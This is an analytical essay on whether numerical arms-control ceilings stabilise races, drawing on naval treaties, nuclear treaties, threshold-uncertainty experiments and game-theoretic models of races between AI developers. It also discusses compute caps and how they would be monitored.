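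In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington took a more favourable view of channelling. He distinguished quantitative races, in which each side builds more of the same weapon, from qualitative ones, in which each tries to invent a better one. He thought quantitative races were more likely to end in war, because they take up a growing share of a country's money and people until one side wants to end the strain. A qualitative race is mainly a contest between laboratories, and a side that falls behind can hope that the next invention will let it catch up. If Huntington is right, a ceiling on numbers may make war less likely because it moves the race into quality. But the effect depends on what is invented. Better missile submarines made a first strike less attractive because they were so hard to find, while putting multiple warheads on land-based missiles made a first strike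 more attractive.

A ceiling may also become a target, as the naval treaty limits did in 1934 when the US Congress authorised building up to them. This can raise the total only if a country would otherwise have stopped lower, which is hard to establish. Japan was about to leave the treaties at the time, and Congress would probably have ordered many of the same ships without the treaties. NATO's members did not treat their limits under the conventional forces treaty as a target, and in 2007 they held about 60 per cent of the weapons allowed.

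Ratios have a different weakness, because they record the balance of power on the day of signing. A country that has grown since then could gain a larger share in an arms race than the ratio allows, and the published figure makes this obvious. Germany after the First World War fits this description because the Versailles limits kept its forces far below what its industry could support. Japan, the usual example, fits it less well. Its planners expected their fleet to fall to 30 per cent of the American one by 1944 in an open race, so the 60 per cent they resented was more than their economy could have sustained without a treaty. Agreeing to renegotiate after a short term allows the ratio to follow shifts in power, although it does little to ease wounded pride.

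If both sides know when an agreement will expire, neither can punish cheating in the final year by withdrawing later, so each may start arming early for fear that the other will. When the pause in battleship construction ended in December 1936, Britain laid down two battleships the next day. However, Germany and Japan were already arming, and Britain would presumably have started sooner without the pause. Major weapons also take years to build, so a government planning a rush has to make preparations that its rival can often see. Nobody has yet confirmed such a rush since New START expired.

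### Hidden weapons under a low ceiling

Low ceilings increase the reward for cheating. Under a treaty that allows 1,550 warheads, a country that hides 100 more adds about 6 per cent to its force. Under a ceiling of 100, the same hidden stock doubles its force, and under a ceiling of zero, it gives the country a monopoly.

The effect on a first strike is even greater. Assume again that an attacker needs two warheads for each silo and that every missile carries one. With 1,550 missiles on each side, a country with 100 extra hidden warheads can attack 825 of its rival's missiles, leaving 725. With 100 missiles on each side, it can attack all of them. Much smaller forces can therefore be less stable in a crisis.

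Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give a condition that shows how much closer the monitoring must be. One state may arm in secret, and another watches it. Their condition for an agreement that relies on the watcher's own intelligence is, leaving out discounting over a single period,

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that one period's secret effort produces the new weapons, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates by saving both sides the cost of arming or fighting. G is what the new weapons are worth to the cheater, compared with the punishment for getting caught, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

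With λ = 0.1, S = 20 and k = 1, the watcher needs an 11 per cent chance of detecting the effort in each period if the hidden weapons are worth 50, 39 per cent if they are worth 100, and 94 per cent if they are worth 200. Coe and Vaynman conclude that states need to watch a technically capable country less closely under a limit of 100 nuclear weapons than under a ban. Similarly, the low compute caps proposed for AI need closer watching than high ones, because a hidden cluster too small to come near a high cap could exceed a low one within weeks.

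The problem is smaller for a country whose missiles are on submarines that nobody can find, because it can still retaliate after a rival doubles a small force. A ban also reduces the problem, since it can be easier to check than a ceiling in one respect. A single weapon proves a violation, so inspectors do not have to count the rest. The 1987 INF Treaty set its limit at zero and removed nearly 2,700 missiles before it failed.

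### Experiments with a known danger point

In laboratory experiments, people can cooperate well when they know the exact threshold for disaster. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy 10 poker chips at €0.10 each and another 10 at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid each member €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

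Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and announced what they each meant to give, but none of this was binding. The researchers varied what the groups knew, with ten groups in each version. In some versions, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In others, the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200. A computerised spinning wheel settled the uncertain values after the students had contributed.

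| What the groups knew | Groups that avoided disaster | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Both the number needed and the loss | 8 of 10 | 151 chips |
| The number needed, but not the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 chips |
| The loss, but not the number needed | 0 of 10 | 77 chips |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 80 chips |

Of the 20 groups that did not know the number needed to avoid disaster, 16 were certain to suffer it. The other four had given themselves a chance of between 7 and 20 per cent of avoiding it, but all four lost when the wheel was spun. Uncertainty about the severity of the disaster made no significant difference.

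The prices explain the result. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine students have given 15 chips each. The tenth can save €15 by giving 15 chips for €6, so the decision is easy. Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group's total is already in that range. One more chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. An expensive chip costs €1 but is worth only €0.20 to the student who buys it, €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the return on every chip. No single student has a reason to buy it, even though the ten together would gain €2 from it.

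When students knew the threshold, about half gave exactly 15 chips, the equal share and the obvious focal point, and 98 per cent gave at least what they had promised. When the threshold was uncertain, about four in five gave less than they had promised.

How much uncertainty is too much depends on the stakes. At the 2012 game's prices, an expensive chip should become worth buying once the uncertain range narrows to about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested whether such a dividing line exists and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty near that line. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews this research and adds that people cooperate more when facing an uncertain threshold than when facing none.

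These results concern a danger point in nature, not a limit that parties choose. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes that "nature herself enforces" an agreement to avoid a catastrophe whose threshold is known. New START's limit of 1,550 warheads has no such enforcement, because exceeding it by one warhead does not cause a disaster. The experiments are therefore not evidence that agreeing on a number makes rivals cooperate.

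If anything, they suggest the opposite. The students who did not know the threshold could set their own target. On average they proposed about 166 chips, more than the other groups, and then gave less than half that number. With no penalty for missing it, the target had very little effect. The students played only once, however, and could not respond to one another's contributions as parties to an arms agreement are supposed to do.

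Barrett and Dannenberg mention that the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, supplied the missing penalty by restricting trade with countries outside it. A country that loses more from the restrictions than it saves by staying out wants to join, as long as enough others do.

### What the record of treaties can show

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on three rivalries and found that what governments chose to limit depended largely on what each side could see. Between the world wars, battleships took years to build in open yards, where spies and newspapers could count them, so governments limited them without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly between civilian and military production, and armies could call up reservists, so governments would have needed inspectors to check limits on aircraft or armies. Britain refused inspections, partly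 because they would have revealed what its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

The central trade-off in the theory is that an agreement needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but inspectors may also learn things that would help their own side in a war. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, no numerical limit will produce an agreement. In the first INF talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, until officials realised what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories. The two sides later agreed on narrower inspections, including the use of a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

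Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. That figure shows how important the cases are, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. They chose the cases for their variety, and other explanations are possible, including the wish for advantage that *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes. Daley expects AI to make the trade-off worse. Software that can detect a forbidden training run in chip records may also reveal a laboratory's research schedule, and a government can keep the records until better software is available.

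Statistical work has concentrated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most members promise to have no nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted 13 earlier studies of whether membership is associated with less proliferation. Six found that it was, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Countries choose whether to join the treaty, which makes its effect hard to measure. A country that never wanted nuclear weapons loses nothing by signing, so members would pursue them less often even if the treaty had no effect. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how likely each country was to join and then comparing members with similar non-members. They put the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members, nearly six times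 as high.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that it is conclusive. Governments that want the bomb hide the fact, so two countries that look alike in the data may have very different intentions. Still, the hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse the result. The study also provides little evidence about ceilings between rivals, because the treaty sets a limit of zero for most members, and many of them were not competing with anyone for nuclear weapons. There have been too few numerical ceilings between great powers for a similar comparison.

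### Models of AI races

Economists and AI researchers have modelled races to build powerful AI for about a decade. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known early model. In it, several teams of differing ability each decide once how much care to take. Care slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. The model does not include a limit or an agreement.

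Its most surprising result is that knowing a rival's progress can make disaster more likely. Suppose that a team can set its care anywhere from 0 to 1, that each unit of care reduces its speed by one unit, and that the leading team is 0.4 ahead. If the rival takes no care at all, the leader can set its care no higher than 0.4 and still win, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. A leader that knows how close its rival is will reduce its care accordingly.

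Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach the opposite conclusion about information, because their firms can respond to each other over time. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 to 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than a racing firm. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster may happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β.

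In the simplest version, the rate of disaster above the safe level is a constant λ, and two cut-offs determine what selfish firms will do:

- If λ is less than (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level at the safe limit cannot sustain permanent restraint.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone.
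- If λ is greater than (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and racing regardless of circumstances is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Greater danger thus makes restraint easier, because each firm has more to lose from its own recklessness. Faster safety research also makes restraint easier, by lowering both cut-offs.

Restraint is harder when a firm sees its rival's latest models only after a delay. In the middle range, a firm that races in secret builds a lead before the rival can react and keeps it afterwards. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 3, firms can sustain restraint with a delay of up to about 0.09 units of time if λ is 0.6, and up to about 0.61 if λ is 0.9. The unit is arbitrary, but the longest tolerable delay grows about sevenfold. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside AI companies could shorten the delay, which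 is a good argument for the commitments that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026.

In other recent models, "threshold" has different meanings. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause, and calculates how severe a catastrophe must be before pausing serves their own interest. It also cites researchers who see the race as a trust dilemma, in which a state prefers to hold back as long as the other does, so it needs reassurance more than threats. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma if the payoff for building alone drops from 4 points to 2.

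*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a game in which the value of advanced AI fluctuates over time and research improves safety at a diminishing rate. Each player's threshold is the point at which it prefers to deploy its system. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies how language models play a repeated race game. A safe choice advances a company by 1 step, while an unsafe one advances it by 1.5 but adds to the risk that it loses everything at the end. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average.

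| Model | Threshold in the model | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | None | – |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Safe level, rising at a fixed speed | Disaster becomes possible above it |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Cost of a catastrophe | Determines when pausing serves a state's interest |
| *Strategic Preemption* | Point of deployment, set by the players' payoffs | Determines when a player releases its system |
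| *Humans Are More Diverse* | None | – |

None of these games starts from a number the players negotiated, so they do not directly test whether a fixed cap would calm an AI race. Fudenberg and Koh's game comes closest, but its safe level is a danger point of the kind that Barrett and Dannenberg's students needed to know. The firms in the game can see exactly where that point is, but real developers cannot, and the experiments suggest that this uncertainty alone could end their restraint.

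In the model, an agreed numerical cap might still help when the danger is in the middle range. Two firms could then go on racing although both would prefer restraint, because each expects the other to race. A cap that both can see could lead each to expect restraint instead. It would have to rise as safety research advanced, or the firms would soon be giving up profits for no gain in safety. When the danger is low, a cap would fail without outside penalties, because each firm would do better by breaking it.
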